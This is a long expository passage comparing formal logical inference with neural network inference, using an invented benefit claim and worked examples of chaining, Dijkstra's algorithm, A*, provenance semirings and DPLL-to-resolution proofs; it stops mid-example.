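# Traceable formal inference: how logical reasoning maps onto known algorithms, and how it compares with neural networks

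## Formal inference, neural inference and the kinds of trace

Formal inference means deriving conclusions from stated premises by explicit rules that apply to the form of the statements. Logic studies it, and computer programs have done it for decades, including early expert systems that used a physician's rules to reach a diagnosis. A neural network instead computes its output by doing arithmetic on its input with many numbers, called weights, which earlier training adjusted using examples. Engineers call this calculation "inference" too.

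Formal and neural inference can both be recorded in full, and such a record is called a trace. The term covers several kinds of document, only some of which contain reasons for the output, so whether a trace helps anyone check or contest a decision depends on its kind.

### Premises, rules and derivations

Take an invented claimant, Ana, who applies for a benefit. She has held registration with the local authority for 18 months, she earns 1,200, and she lives in a household of three, for which the income limit is 1,500. The benefit has four rules:

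- R1: a person is eligible if they are resident and on low income.
- R2: a person is resident if they are a citizen.
- R3: a person is resident if they have held registration for at least 12 months.
- R4: a person is on low income if their income is at or below the limit for their household.

Each fact in Ana's file and each of the four rules is a *statement*, a sentence that is either true or false. The statements an argument starts from are its *premises*, and the statement it arrives at is its *conclusion*. An *inference rule* is a pattern for getting from some statements to another. Ana's case needs only one, which derives B from "B if A" and A. Strictly, R1 to R4 are premises and the inference rule operates on them, though programmers call both of them rules. The pattern depends only on form, so every step would still work if "eligible" were replaced by "left-handed" throughout. R1 to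 R4 cover any person, so a program must first substitute Ana for "a person". Genesereth and Ginsberg (1985) call the search for matching substitutions *unification* in *Logic Programming*, an introduction to programs that consist of such statements.

A *derivation* is the tree of facts and rule applications that supports one conclusion. Guttman (2010), in *Propositional Deduction via Sequent Calculus*, describes a deduction system as a collection of formal rules for constructing derivations step by step, with finitely many premises in force at any stage. Ana's derivation has three steps:

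1. Ana has held registration for 18 months, which is at least 12. By R3, Ana is resident.
2. Ana earns 1,200, and the limit for a household of three is 1,500. By R4, Ana is on low income.
3. Ana is resident and on low income. By R1, Ana is eligible.

The logical case for believing line 3 rests on derivability and validity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) distinguishes. An argument is derivable if the inference rules lead from its premises to its conclusion. It is valid if no interpretation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. *Soundness* means that every derivable argument is valid, so true premises never lead to a false conclusion. *Completeness* means the converse, that every valid argument is derivable. An inference pattern that went from "B if A" and B to A would be unsound. Under R2, all citizens are resident, and Ana is resident,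 so this pattern would lead to the conclusion that she is a citizen, which her file does not support. A system that could handle only rules with a single condition would be sound but incomplete, because it could never apply R1.

Genesereth and Ginsberg note that conclusions are guaranteed to be correct as long as the premises are. If a clerk mistyped Ana's income, the conclusion can be false even if all three steps are valid. The conclusion also depends on how the regulation was translated into rules, which is easier to overlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sentence "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which has two readings in English. In a formal language, the writer must choose one by placing parentheses. Whoever translated the benefit regulation into R1 to R4 made similar choices, and a derivation cannot show whether they were good ones.

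Inference rules also permit steps without fixing which comes next, so in Ana's file R3 can be applied before or after R4. An *algorithm* specifies the next step. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Terms, Glossary of* defines it as a mechanical procedure that carries out a computation in a finite number of steps, from certain types of data to certain types of results. In logic programming, as Genesereth and Ginsberg present it, the programmer writes down only what is true of the subject, and a general-purpose inference procedure selects the operations. This selection, called the control strategy, makes formal inference an algorithm as well as a piece of logic. It may work back from the goal (backward chaining) or forward from the facts (forward chaining).

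### The other sense of "inference"

In machine learning, training fixes a network's weights, and inference is the later step in which the network computes an output from an input. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises", which covers both logical inference and this neural kind. The standard takes its definition from a 2015 vocabulary and adds models, features and raw data to the things that may serve as premises. With that addition, the pixels of a photograph are a premise, and a network that labels the photograph is drawing a conclusion.

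European law uses a similarly broad notion of inference. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a system must be able to infer to count as an AI system. In its *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the European Commission interprets "infer" to cover both producing outputs, mostly while a system is in use, and deriving models from data, mostly while engineers are building it. The Commission counts both machine learning and logic-based approaches as inference techniques, but it repeats the Act's exclusion of systems based on rules defined solely by people "to automatically execute operations". A program that only ran R1 to R4 might or might not be excluded. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission says that each system needs its own assessment.

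The word "inference" has too many meanings to use in a comparison without defining it. Here, *formal inference* means deriving conclusions from stated premises by explicit rules, and *neural inference* means computing a trained network's output from an input by arithmetic on its learned weights.

### Ana's claim in a two-unit network

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) write in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic idea of neural networks has not changed since their origins. Weighted links connect simple units, and each unit's activity depends on the weighted sum of the activities of the units that feed into it.

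This example uses a network small enough to work through by hand, with two inputs, two intermediate units and one output. Its weights are made up rather than trained. For Ana, the inputs are the years since her registration (1.5) and her income divided by the limit (0.8). Each intermediate unit applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output unit applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

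- h1 = ReLU(2 × 1.5 − 0.8 − 1) = 1.2
- h2 = ReLU(−1.5 + 3 × 0.8 − 0.4) = 0.5
- score = sigmoid(1.5 × 1.2 − 0.8 × 0.5) = sigmoid(1.4) ≈ 0.80

If the office approves every score above 0.5, Ana receives her benefit. The three lines record every operation, and anyone with a calculator can repeat them. They are also a derivation, by the rules of arithmetic, of the statement "the score is 0.80". But the statement "Ana is eligible" does not follow from them, because they contain no mention of residence, no threshold of 12 months, and no reason why a score of 0.80 should entitle anyone to the benefit.

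Reasons inferred from the weights can misrepresent how the network decides. The value of h1 rises with years of registration and falls with income, so it might be labelled "settled and poor", but a long registration can make it high even when income is over the limit. Someone with three years of registration and an income 20 per cent above the limit fails R4 and has no claim under the rules. The network gives them h1 = 3.8, h2 = 0.2 and a score of 0.996, which means approval. Someone with exactly 12 months of registration and Ana's income is eligible under the rules, but the network gives them h1 = 0.2, h2 = 1.0 and a score of 0.38, which means refusal. In this network a long registration makes up for excess income, whereas R1 requires both conditions. Ana's case does not reveal this difference, because the rules and the network agree on it.

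This depends on the particular weights. Other weights would follow the four rules more closely, and a network with steep enough thresholds could match them on practically every case. But its record for Ana would still consist of a few sums, and finding out what policy the weights implement would still take a separate investigation. Reading the weights closely is also not much help with full-size networks, because modern networks have millions, billions or trillions of parameters, according to Griffiths and colleagues.

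### Execution log, derivation, certificate, explanation

An *execution log* is the record of everything a program did, in the order it did it, dead ends included. Suppose a program handles Ana's claim by starting from the goal and trying the rules in the order of the list:

1. Goal: Ana is eligible. R1 replaces it with two subgoals, residence and low income.
2. Subgoal: Ana is resident. R2 would establish it if Ana were a citizen.
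3. The file contains no such fact. Abandon R2.
4. R3 applies, since 18 is at least 12. Ana is resident.
5. Subgoal: Ana is on low income. R4 applies, since 1,200 is at most 1,500.
6. Ana is eligible.

The derivation correctly omits the attempt with R2, because the conclusion does not depend on it. But an auditor who wants to know whether the program looked up Ana's citizenship needs the log.

The gap widens quickly with the size of the problem. Genesereth and Ginsberg print both a log and a proof for a family tree in which Art is the grandparent of Coe. The log has eleven lines. In one, the program tries Art as somebody's mother. In three more it follows his son Bob, who is not Coe's parent, and in another it checks whether Art's other son, Bud, is Coe's mother. Without these dead ends, the proof takes six lines. A program may keep only the proof, which leaves a derivation without a log.

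A log can also exist without a derivation. If we raise Ana's income to 1,600, the program stops at line 5, leaving a full log but no proof that she is eligible. It has not proved her ineligible either, because R1 to R4 give sufficient conditions for the benefit without ruling out other ways to qualify. To refuse Ana, the office must also assume that the rules and the file are complete, so that anything that does not follow from them is false. Logicians call this the closed-world assumption. Programs often build it in without making it explicit, and a refused claimant may have good grounds to challenge it, for example if she is a citizen and nobody entered that fact.

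A *certificate* is an object that comes with an answer and lets an independent checker confirm it. If a program reports that 8,633 is not a prime number and supplies the factors 89 and 97, the checker can confirm this with one multiplication. The factors don't show how the program found them, so this is a certificate without a log. Ana's derivation can also serve as a certificate if the checker has the facts and the four rules and can confirm the three steps. The checker can redo the network's sums, but this confirms only the score, not whether Ana is eligible.

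An *explanation* is what someone tells a person so that they understand why an output came about. The simplest explanation is the derivation, given one layer at a time. In the system that Genesereth and Ginsberg describe, a user who is told that Art is Cap's grandparent can ask "Why?" The system replies with the two parent relations behind the answer and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The user can then ask why Art is Bob's parent, and the system replies that Art is Bob's father and fathers are parents.

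That method has limits, which appeared in the first expert systems, where users were shown the rules that had led to a decision. *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a survey by Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), reports that the main complaint was that users saw the rules without learning the system's general goals or its strategy. Some later systems tried to display the strategy, and others tried to work out what the user already knew. The survey concludes that modern symbolic systems can hardly count as explainable "just by virtue of being symbolic". This conclusion rests on a review of methods, written entirely by researchers at the research arm of the telecommunications company Ericsson. The survey describes tests with human readers as immature, so it cannot show which kind of explanation people follow best.

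Čyras and colleagues describe a notion of explanation in the logical literature that doesn't involve steps. An explanation of a statement is a minimal consistent set of statements from which it follows. "Minimal" means that if any member is removed, the statement no longer follows from the rest. For Ana, the set contains R1, R3, R4 and the relevant facts from her file, but not R2. This answers "why?". A refused claimant is more likely to ask "why not?" or "what would have to change?", which their survey treats separately. For the version of Ana who earns 1,600, there is no derivation to present, but "Your income is 100 above the limit" answers both questions.

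An explanation can also have no connection to how the output was produced. The office could use the network and write to Ana that she qualifies because her income is below the limit and she has held registration for at least 12 months. Both statements about Ana are true, and the letter would persuade most readers. But the same network refuses the claimant with the same income and exactly 12 months of registration, who also meets both conditions. The letter therefore has low *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated explanation reports what actually produced the output. A letter like this can be wrong about how the decision was made even when it is easier to read than a log, derivation or certificate.

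### What it means for a system to run an algorithm

One objection to this contrast is that the processor running Ana's four rules also only operates on numbers. A record of its individual instructions would contain no reasons, just like the network's sums. So why describe one machine as applying R3 and the other as multiplying?

David Marr's three levels of analysis, as Griffiths and colleagues summarise them, provide the terms for an answer. The *computational* level concerns the abstract problem a system solves and what an ideal solution looks like. The *algorithmic* level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to reach or approximate that solution. The *implementation* level concerns the physical realisation. Marr illustrated the distinction with bird flight, where aerodynamics explains why a bird can fly at all and an account of feathers, muscles and bones describes how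 it does so.

In Ana's case, the problem is to decide which claimants are eligible under R1 to R4. One algorithm tries R2, then R3, then R4. Another derives everything that follows from the file and then looks for "eligible". A server or a clerk with a pencil can carry out either one. Saying that a system *runs* an algorithm is a claim about the middle level, that the algorithm's states and steps correspond to states and changes in the machine. We know how they correspond in the rule program because programmers wrote the algorithm and a compiler translated it into instructions. Nobody wrote the algorithm for a trained network, so researchers have to look for one, and they have found pieces of recognisable algorithms in some networks.

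Correct answers are weak evidence about the middle level. Griffiths and colleagues point out that formal logic may describe either the problem a mind faces or the procedure it uses to solve it. Observers who see behaviour that fits logic are tempted to assume that logic describes the procedure, but a different mechanism may approximate the same solution very well. They argue that, since neural networks now display abilities once thought to require symbols, those abilities no longer show that people reason with symbols. They also grant that a network might produce the behaviour by implementing a symbolic system. Only examining the mechanism can settle whether it does. The two-unit network fails at an earlier stage, since the cases of the claimant with 12 months and the claimant above the limit show that it does not solve the problem the rules define.

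### Strengths of each kind

If the rules of inference are sound and the premises are true, formal inference cannot produce a false conclusion. This guarantee does not depend on testing, so it covers cases nobody has tried. A reader can also find the source of an error by checking the derivation line by line. If Ana's derivation ends in a wrong result, either a fact in the file is false, one of the four rules misstates the law, or a step does not match the rule it cites. If the limit for a household of three rises to 1,700, the office only has to change one number. Genesereth and Ginsberg count this ease of revision among the chief advantages of the approach, since new information goes into the description of the subject and the algorithm stays the same.

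They wrote as advocates, but they openly acknowledge the drawbacks. Automated reasoning is combinatorial because each conclusion allows further inferences, and a badly ordered set of statements can make a simple question take a great deal of computation to answer. Many programmers therefore write their descriptions to suit the reasoning system, which compromises the ideal of stating only what is true. The more basic limitation is that somebody must be able to state the premises at all.

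Nobody can write down the rules for much of what people do easily. The European Commission uses the example of a spam filter, which instead learns patterns from emails that people have labelled and uses them to classify new ones. Deep networks go further and learn the relevant features from raw data, so engineers don't have to specify them. Language models handle combinations that are unlikely to have appeared in their training. Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67 per cent of sentences from GPT-2, now a very old model, had a syntactic structure absent from its training data. They also report that vision-language models were comparable to people at verifying whether a generated picture matched its description.

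Language models have weaknesses that derivations exclude. The same review reports that a change of capitalisation, a misspelling or a shift in tone can lead a language model to respond unsafely to a dangerous request, and that knowledge of the world interferes with language models' judgements of logical validity, as it does with people's. A rule that applies only to form prevents such interference. According to ISO/IEC, symbolic systems produce declarative outputs, whereas subsymbolic systems, which include neural networks, produce outputs with a given probability of error. An office that handles ten thousand claims can use that probability to estimate how many will go wrong, but not to identify which ones.

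Ana's office could use both kinds of inference on one claim. A neural network can read her income well from a photographed payslip, which no list of rules about pixels could do reliably. The figure then enters the file as a premise, and R4 applies to it like any other. If the network misreads 1,200 as 1,700, the program will refuse her claim even though each of its steps is correct. The log will contain the 1,700, which Ana can compare with her payslip.

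## How rules and a search order make familiar algorithms

Ana's four rules can be applied in many orders, and a program has to choose one. Kowalski (1979), in *Algorithm = Logic + Control*, generalizes this by dividing any algorithm into a logic component, which is the knowledge it uses, and a control component, which is the strategy for using that knowledge. The logic determines what the algorithm computes, and the control affects only its efficiency.

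His first example defines the factorial with two logical statements. The factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of x + 1 is (x + 1) times the factorial of x. A program can start from 0 and derive 1, 1, 2, 6 and so on, which behaves like a loop. It can also start from the factorial of 3, reduce that to the factorial of 2, and continue down to 0, which behaves like recursion. Both methods use the same two statements, though programmers learn loops and recursion as different techniques.

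If Kowalski is right, a log of rule applications is also a log of an algorithm's steps, and a reader who knows the algorithm should be able to recognise it in the log.

### Ana's claim, backward and forward

Kowalski works mainly with Horn rules, which have one conclusion and any number of conditions, all of which must hold. R1 to R4 are Horn rules. The execution log of Ana's claim in the previous section came from backward chaining, which Kowalski calls top-down. When R2 failed, the program backtracked, which means it returned to an earlier choice, and tried R3 instead.

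Forward chaining, or bottom-up reasoning, starts from the file:

1. The file contains 18 months of registration, an income of 1,200 and a household of three.
2. R3 applies to the registration. Add "Ana is resident".
3. R4 applies to the income and the household. Add "Ana is on low income".
4. R1 applies to the two new statements. Add "Ana is eligible".

If the program works forward from known facts, it never tries R2, because the file has no fact about citizenship. The backward log records a failed attempt at R2 but otherwise contains the same derivation, in which R3 and R4 supply the two conditions of R1. An auditor would therefore find a check of Ana's citizenship only in the backward log, even though the rules, the file and the decision are identical.

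Forward chaining can also waste effort by deriving facts that the goal doesn't need. If the office's rules also covered parking permits and the file listed Ana's car, the program might work out her right to a permit before working out her benefit. In Kowalski's family tree example, a forward program trying to prove that Zeus is a grandparent of Harmonia may first derive the irrelevant fact that Hera is a parent of Ares.

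Control also includes the order of R1's two conditions. If Ana earns 1,600, a backward program that starts with residence checks her citizenship and registration before it fails on income. A program that starts with income fails immediately, without checking residence. The best order can depend on the question, as in Kowalski's example of a database of suppliers, parts and deliveries. The system should look up pens first to find out who supplies them, but start with Jones to find out what Jones supplies. Database systems choose the order automatically, so users only have to state their question.

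### Finding a path by deduction

Kowalski represents a map of one-way connections by rules such as "Go(B) if Go(A)", meaning that B can be reached if A can. The fact Go(A) marks the start, and Go(Z) is the goal. His map includes the connections A→B, A→C, B→D, B→E, E→X, X→Z, Y→Z, U→Y and V→Y.

Forward chaining on these rules is search from the start. It derives Go(B) and Go(C) from Go(A), then Go(D) and Go(E) from Go(B), then Go(X), and finally Go(Z). It may waste effort on C and D, which don't lead to Z, but it never reaches Y, U or V. Backward chaining is search from the goal. It replaces Go(Z) with Go(X) or Go(Y) and works back through E and B to A. It may waste effort on Y, U and V, but it never reaches C or D. Both directions find the same derivation, through A, B, E, X and Z. Working from both ends is bidirectional search.

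The rules also don't determine how a program handles alternatives. A forward program can use depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before trying another. It might derive B and then D, find nothing further, return to B, and continue through E and X to Z without deriving C. Breadth-first search instead extends every path by one step before extending any of them further, so the program derives B and C, then D and E, then X, then Z.

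The principle that control affects only efficiency needs a qualification, because bad control can also prevent a program from ever reaching an answer, though it cannot make sound rules produce a false one. Suppose the map also has a connection E→B, creating a loop between B and E. A backward, depth-first program that tries the new rule first will replace Go(B) with Go(E), then Go(E) with Go(B), and so on forever. It never reports Go(Z), even though Go(Z) follows from the rules. A breadth-first program will also try the rule that leads to A, and will find the route. Kowalski limits his claim to strategies that leave the meaning of the logic intact, and calls this a first approximation.

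### Fibonacci numbers and sorting

The direction of reasoning can greatly change how much work a computation takes. In Kowalski's definition, the 0th and 1st Fibonacci numbers are both 1, and every later one is the sum of the two before it. To compute the 30th number, a backward program has to compute the 29th and the 28th. To compute the 29th, it has to compute the 28th again, along with the 27th. This repetition grows exponentially, and the program makes 2,692,537 calls in total, counting those that only look up the 0th or 1st number. A forward program starts from the two known numbers, does 29 additions, and stores only the last two numbers at any time.

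Kowalski treats this as an exception, because he expects recursive definitions to run more efficiently backward. He also reports an observation by the computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel that forward chaining loses its advantage if the backward program solves each subproblem only once and reuses the answer. According to Kowalski, reusing answers this way applies a general proof procedure by David Warren. When the rules are a grammar, Warren's procedure behaves like Earley's algorithm, a standard method for parsing sentences.

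Better control alone does not make every correct definition of sorting efficient. One correct definition is that y is the sorted version of x if y is a permutation of x and is in order. A program that takes the two conditions in turn generates whole permutations and tests whether each is in order. A list of ten different items has 3,628,800 permutations. The program can save work by checking the order each time it places an item and abandoning bad arrangements early. But Kowalski finds none of the strategies for this definition efficient enough to count as a reasonable sorting algorithm.

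Kowalski gets an efficient sorting algorithm by changing the logic. The new rule takes the first item of the list, divides the rest into items no larger than it and items larger than it, sorts both parts by the same rule, and joins the results with the first item between them. For the list (4, 2, 7, 1), the rule sets 4 aside and divides the rest into (2, 1) and (7). Sorting the parts gives (1, 2) and (7), and joining them with 4 in between gives (1, 2, 4, 7). This is quicksort, and Kowalski notes that even the simplest backward strategy runs it efficiently.

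The features that identify an algorithm can therefore be in either the logic or the control. In the map example, depth-first and breadth-first search differ in their control. In sorting, quicksort is identified by how it divides items into smaller and larger ones, which is part of the logic.

### Lightest derivations

Many standard algorithms look for the best answer, such as the shortest route or the most probable reading of a sentence. Describing them as inference requires rules with weights. In *The Generalized A\* Architecture*, Felzenszwalb and McAllester (2007) define a *lightest derivation problem* by a set of statements, a set of weighted rules and a goal. Each rule has a function g that never gives a negative number. If the rule's conditions have weights w₁ to wₙ, its conclusion has weight g(w₁, …, wₙ). Applying these functions from the leaves of a derivation tree to its root gives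 the derivation's weight. The problem is to find a minimum-weight derivation of the goal.

Take a map with a start s, a destination t, and five one-way roads:

- s→a costs 2
- s→b costs 5
- a→b costs 1
- b→t costs 3
- a→t costs 7

Felzenszwalb and McAllester's rules for shortest paths apply directly. The first rule is that there is a path to the start s with weight 0. The second is that if there is a path to x with weight w, then a road from x to y gives a path to y with weight w plus the weight of the road. The destination t has three derivations, one for each route. The route through a and b has weight 6, the one through b alone has weight 8, and the one through a alone has weight 9.

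A program can find the lightest derivation without listing all the routes. It keeps a queue of candidates and repeatedly removes the lightest one. If it has already settled the weight of that place, it discards the candidate. Otherwise it settles the weight, applies every rule that the newly settled place makes available, and adds the conclusions to the queue. On this map, the log is:

1. Remove s = 0 and settle it. Add a = 2 and b = 5.
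2. Remove a = 2 and settle it. Add b = 3 and t = 9.
3. Remove b = 3 and settle it. Add t = 6.
4. Remove b = 5. The program has already settled b, so discard this candidate.
5. Remove t = 6, settle it and stop.

This is the shortest-path algorithm that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It settles a at 2, b at 3 and t at 6, in that order. The program can safely settle b at 3 because every other candidate weighs at least 3 and adding a road never reduces a path's weight, so no path it finds later can reach b with a weight below 3.

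Knuth (1977), in *A Generalization of Dijkstra's Algorithm*, extended this method from graphs to grammars, whose rules can combine several parts. Nederhof (2003), in *Weighted Deductive Parsing and Knuth's Algorithm*, describes the extended algorithm and states that it is correct if making a rule's condition heavier never makes the conclusion lighter, and if a conclusion weighs at least as much as each of its conditions. Summing non-negative weights meets both requirements.

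Ana's rules need this extension because R1 has two conditions. Suppose another claimant, Ben, is a citizen and has also held registration for years. A clerk needs 10 minutes to check his passport, 3 to check his registration and 5 to check his income. Ben's eligibility can be derived through citizenship in 15 minutes or through registration in 8. Knuth's algorithm settles residence at 3, low income at 5 and eligibility at 8, then stops with the passport check still in the queue.

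### The same rules in other orders

Dynamic programming also applies the path rules, but in an order chosen before any weights are known. As Felzenszwalb and McAllester use the term, it requires an ordering in which every statement comes after the statements it could depend on. On the five-road map that ordering is s, a, b, t. The program computes a = 2, then b = min(5, 2 + 1) = 3, then t = min(3 + 3, 2 + 7) = 6, without using a queue. Its running time is proportional to the number of rules, whereas the queue in Knuth's algorithm adds a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of statements.

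Dynamic programming cannot be used in this form if the roads make a loop, because no place on the loop can come first in the fixed order. It also computes a weight for every place, including those farther away than the destination. But it can handle rules with negative weights that Dijkstra's method gets wrong. If another place, d, were 4 from s and had a road to a with a weight of −3, the lightest path to a would weigh 1. Dijkstra's method would settle a at 2 before considering d, while dynamic programming would compute d first and get 1.

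A* search also uses a queue, but each candidate's priority is its weight plus an estimate of the weight remaining to the goal. Suppose d is 4 from s, as before, but its only onward road leads to t and has weight 10. Dijkstra's algorithm settles d before t because d's weight of 4 is less than t's weight of 6, even though the route through d has a total weight of 14. With exact estimates of 4 from a, 3 from b and 10 from d, A* gives every candidate on the best route a priority of 6 and d a priority of 14, so it reaches t without settling d.

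Exact estimates are rarely available, since they would require knowing the answer. Felzenszwalb and McAllester require only that a candidate's priority never fall as its derivation grows, and they show how to get estimates that meet this condition by solving a simplified problem. For a Rubik's cube, one can count the moves needed to put only the corners in place, and solving the whole cube must take at least that many. Felzenszwalb and McAllester's own contribution is a version of A* that works with any weighted rules of this kind, including rules with several conditions. If every estimate is zero, it becomes Knuth's algorithm.

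Huang's *Advanced Dynamic Programming in Computational Linguistics* (2008) arranges these algorithms in a grid by the shape of the rules and the order of work. The grid includes Viterbi's 1967 algorithm, a fixed-order method that language researchers use to label the words in a sentence.

| | Order fixed in advance | Best candidate first |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with one condition | Viterbi | Dijkstra, A* |
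| Rules with several conditions | Generalised Viterbi | Knuth, A* |

Neither column is always faster. Huang estimates that Dijkstra's algorithm beats Viterbi's if r log r is less than V, where V is the number of places and r is the destination's rank among them, from best to worst. With 1,000 places, and ignoring constant factors, the destination would have to rank in about the top 140. In parsing, the destination usually ranks lower. Nederhof explains that a complete sentence contains all the smaller phrases, so its derivation tends to weigh more than theirs, and Knuth's algorithm settles almost everything else first. He supports this with other researchers' observations and doesn't report an experiment of his own.

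### Keeping every derivation

These searches report one best derivation, but database researchers often want to know every way an answer depends on the data. In *Provenance Semirings*, Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007) tag each stored fact and combine the tags as the rules combine the facts. They multiply the tags of facts used together in a derivation, and add the products when a conclusion has several derivations. The resulting expression is the conclusion's *provenance*.

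On the five-road map, let sa be the tag of the road from s to a, and likewise for the others. The provenance of a is sa. The provenance of b is sb + sa·ab, because there are two ways to get there. For t it is (sb + sa·ab)·bt + sa·at, which multiplies out to:

sa·ab·bt + sb·bt + sa·at

Each product is one route, and the factors are the roads it needs.

Green and colleagues let plus and times be any pair of operations that forms a *commutative semiring*. Both operations must give the same result in any order and grouping, and times must distribute over plus. There must also be a 0 and a 1 such that adding 0 or multiplying by 1 changes nothing, and multiplying by 0 gives 0. If plus means "take the minimum" and times means "add", the expression becomes min(2 + 1 + 3, 5 + 3, 2 + 7) = min(6, 8, 9) = 6, which is the length of the shortest route. If plus means "or" and times means "and", it shows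 whether t can be reached. With ordinary arithmetic and a tag of 1 for every road, it gives 3, the number of routes.

We can also use the expression to see how a change in the facts affects the answer. If the road from b to t closes, only sa·at remains, so t is still reachable, at a cost of 9. A plain list of the contributing facts would not show this. Green and colleagues give an example in which two answers to a query both depend on facts r and s, but the first has the provenance 2s² + rs and the second has 2r² + rs. If r turns out to be unreliable, the first answer still has support from s alone, but the second loses every term.

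A loop can give the sum infinitely many terms. If a traveller can circle between two places on the way to t, each number of circuits gives a separate derivation of t. Counting the derivations then gives infinity, but the minimum is still finite because extra circuits never lower a route's total.

*A Practical Dynamic Programming Approach to Datalog Provenance Computation* (Ramusat, Maniu and Senellart, 2021) shows how to compute provenance with a version of Knuth's algorithm for Datalog, a language of Horn rules for querying databases. It translates a Datalog program into a network whose derivations match the program's proofs one for one, and proves that an answer's provenance equals the best weight in the network. The algorithm then applies, provided that adding 1 to any element of the semiring gives 1. For shortest paths, addition means taking the minimum and the semiring's 1 is a length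 of zero, so the condition holds as long as no length is negative, which is the same restriction Dijkstra's algorithm relies on.

Counting routes does not meet this condition, since 1 + 1 is 2. In the log of Dijkstra's algorithm, the program discarded b = 5 because there was a shorter path to b. This is harmless when finding the shortest route, but a count would miss one of the three routes.

### Whether a trace identifies the algorithm

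Kowalski concedes that the distinction between logic and control is "not wholly unambiguous", and shows this by describing the map differently. The facts are now connections such as Go(A, B), meaning that one can go from A to B. A single rule joins them: Go(x, y) if Go(x, z) and Go(z, y). The goal is Go(A, Z).

A backward program replaces this goal with two subgoals, getting from A to some place z and getting from z to Z. It searches from the start if it works first on the subgoal that contains A, and from the goal if it works first on the one that contains Z. Searching from the start was forward chaining under the earlier rules, but under the new rule it is backward chaining with a particular choice of subgoal, even though the program may visit the same places in the same order. Forward chaining from the new facts instead derives every pair of places with a path between them.

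You therefore can't tell from a log of visited places which parts of the algorithm are logic and which are control. Kowalski prefers to leave as much of the efficiency as possible to the control, so that the rules can be simpler and more obviously correct. This is good advice for writing a program, but it doesn't make it false to describe the same program with more of the efficiency in the rules.

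Different algorithms can also leave the same trace. On the five-road map, Dijkstra's algorithm and dynamic programming both settle s, a, b and t in that order, with the same weights, so a log of settled weights is identical for both. The difference shows in a fuller log that includes the discarded candidate b = 5, or when the map changes. If the road from s to b costs 1 instead of 5, Dijkstra's algorithm settles b before a, while dynamic programming still settles a first because its order is fixed.

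Even with a full log, the name of the algorithm depends partly on convention. A run of Dijkstra's algorithm is also a run of A* with every estimate set to zero. Huang counts Dijkstra's algorithm as a form of dynamic programming, whereas Felzenszwalb and McAllester reserve that term for methods whose order doesn't depend on the weights found along the way.

A trace alone therefore does not establish which algorithm a program runs. It shows which rules the program applied to one input, and in what order. The claim that a program runs Dijkstra's algorithm also covers what it would do on other maps, and checking that requires the program's text or further tests. In formal inference the text is usually available, because somebody wrote both the rules and the strategy.

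## How satisfiability search corresponds to logical proof

Horn rules such as R1 to R4 have a single conclusion, so they cannot express that a class must meet on either Monday or Tuesday. A program given many such statements has to guess, work out what follows, and withdraw the guess if it leads to a contradiction. When every guess fails, the log of this trial and error contains a proof that no solution exists. Theorists have established which kind of proof each search method can produce.

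### The satisfiability problem and DPLL

A propositional formula combines variables that can each be true or false. Programs usually take the formula as a list of *clauses*. A clause joins *literals* by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. An assignment of true or false to the variables satisfies the formula if it makes at least one literal true in every clause. The satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether a formula has a satisfying assignment, and a SAT solver is a program that does this.

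A formula with n variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, and no known method is fast on every formula. Yet *Proof Complexity and SAT Solving* (Buss and Nordström, 2019) reports that solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware and software verification with hundreds of thousands or even millions of variables. It also reports that researchers can construct formulas with a few hundred variables that defeat the best solvers.

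Most solvers descend from DPLL, a procedure from the early 1960s that takes its name from Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It repeats these steps, using the first that applies:

1. If the assignment so far satisfies every clause, report it and stop.
2. If all the literals of some clause are false, return to the latest choice whose other value is untried, and switch to that value. If no such choice remains, report that the formula is unsatisfiable.
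3. If all but one of a clause's literals are false and the last is unassigned, make the last one true. This is called unit propagation.
4. Choose an unassigned variable and give it a value.

DPLL can show that the formula with the four clauses (p or q), (p or not-q), (not-p or q) and (not-p or not-q) is unsatisfiable. If it first makes p false, the clause (p or q) forces q to be true, which makes (p or not-q) false. DPLL then goes back and makes p true. Now (not-p or q) forces q to be true, which makes (not-p or not-q) false. Both values of p have failed, so no assignment satisfies the formula.

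### From a failed search to a proof

*Resolution* is an inference rule that combines "x or A" with "not-x or B" into "A or B". It is sound because A must hold if x is false, and B must hold if x is true.

Each half of the failed search becomes one resolution step. When p was false, the clauses (p or q) and (p or not-q) made conflicting demands on q. Resolving them on q gives p, which rules out that half of the search. The other half gives not-p in the same way. The whole proof has seven lines:

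1. p or q (given)
2. p or not-q (given)
3. p (from 1 and 2)
4. not-p or q (given)
5. not-p or not-q (given)
6. not-p (from 4 and 5)
7. contradiction (from 3 and 6)

Line 7 is the empty clause, which has no literals, so no assignment can satisfy it. A proof that ends with the empty clause is called a *refutation* of the formula.

The same conversion works for every failed DPLL search. It treats each forced value as a choice whose other value fails at once, and labels each dead end with the clause that failed there. Working back towards the start, at each choice of a variable x it resolves the clauses from the two branches on x, or keeps one of them unchanged if that clause doesn't contain x. The resulting clause is always false under the choices that led to that point. No choices have been made at the start, so the clause there must be the empty clause, the only one that is false without any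 choices.

The resulting proof is no larger than the search, as Beame, Kautz and Sabharwal (2011) note in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Potential of Clause Learning*. It is also *tree-like*, meaning it uses each derived clause only once. *Resolution Trees with Lemmas* (Buss, Hoffmann and Johannsen, 2008) describes the reverse conversion, which turns any tree-like refutation into a DPLL run that takes roughly as many steps as the refutation has lines.

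General resolution lets a proof use a derived clause as often as it likes. Buss and Nordström give a refutation of these five clauses:

- x or y
- x or not-y or z
- not-x or z
- not-y or not-z
- y or not-z

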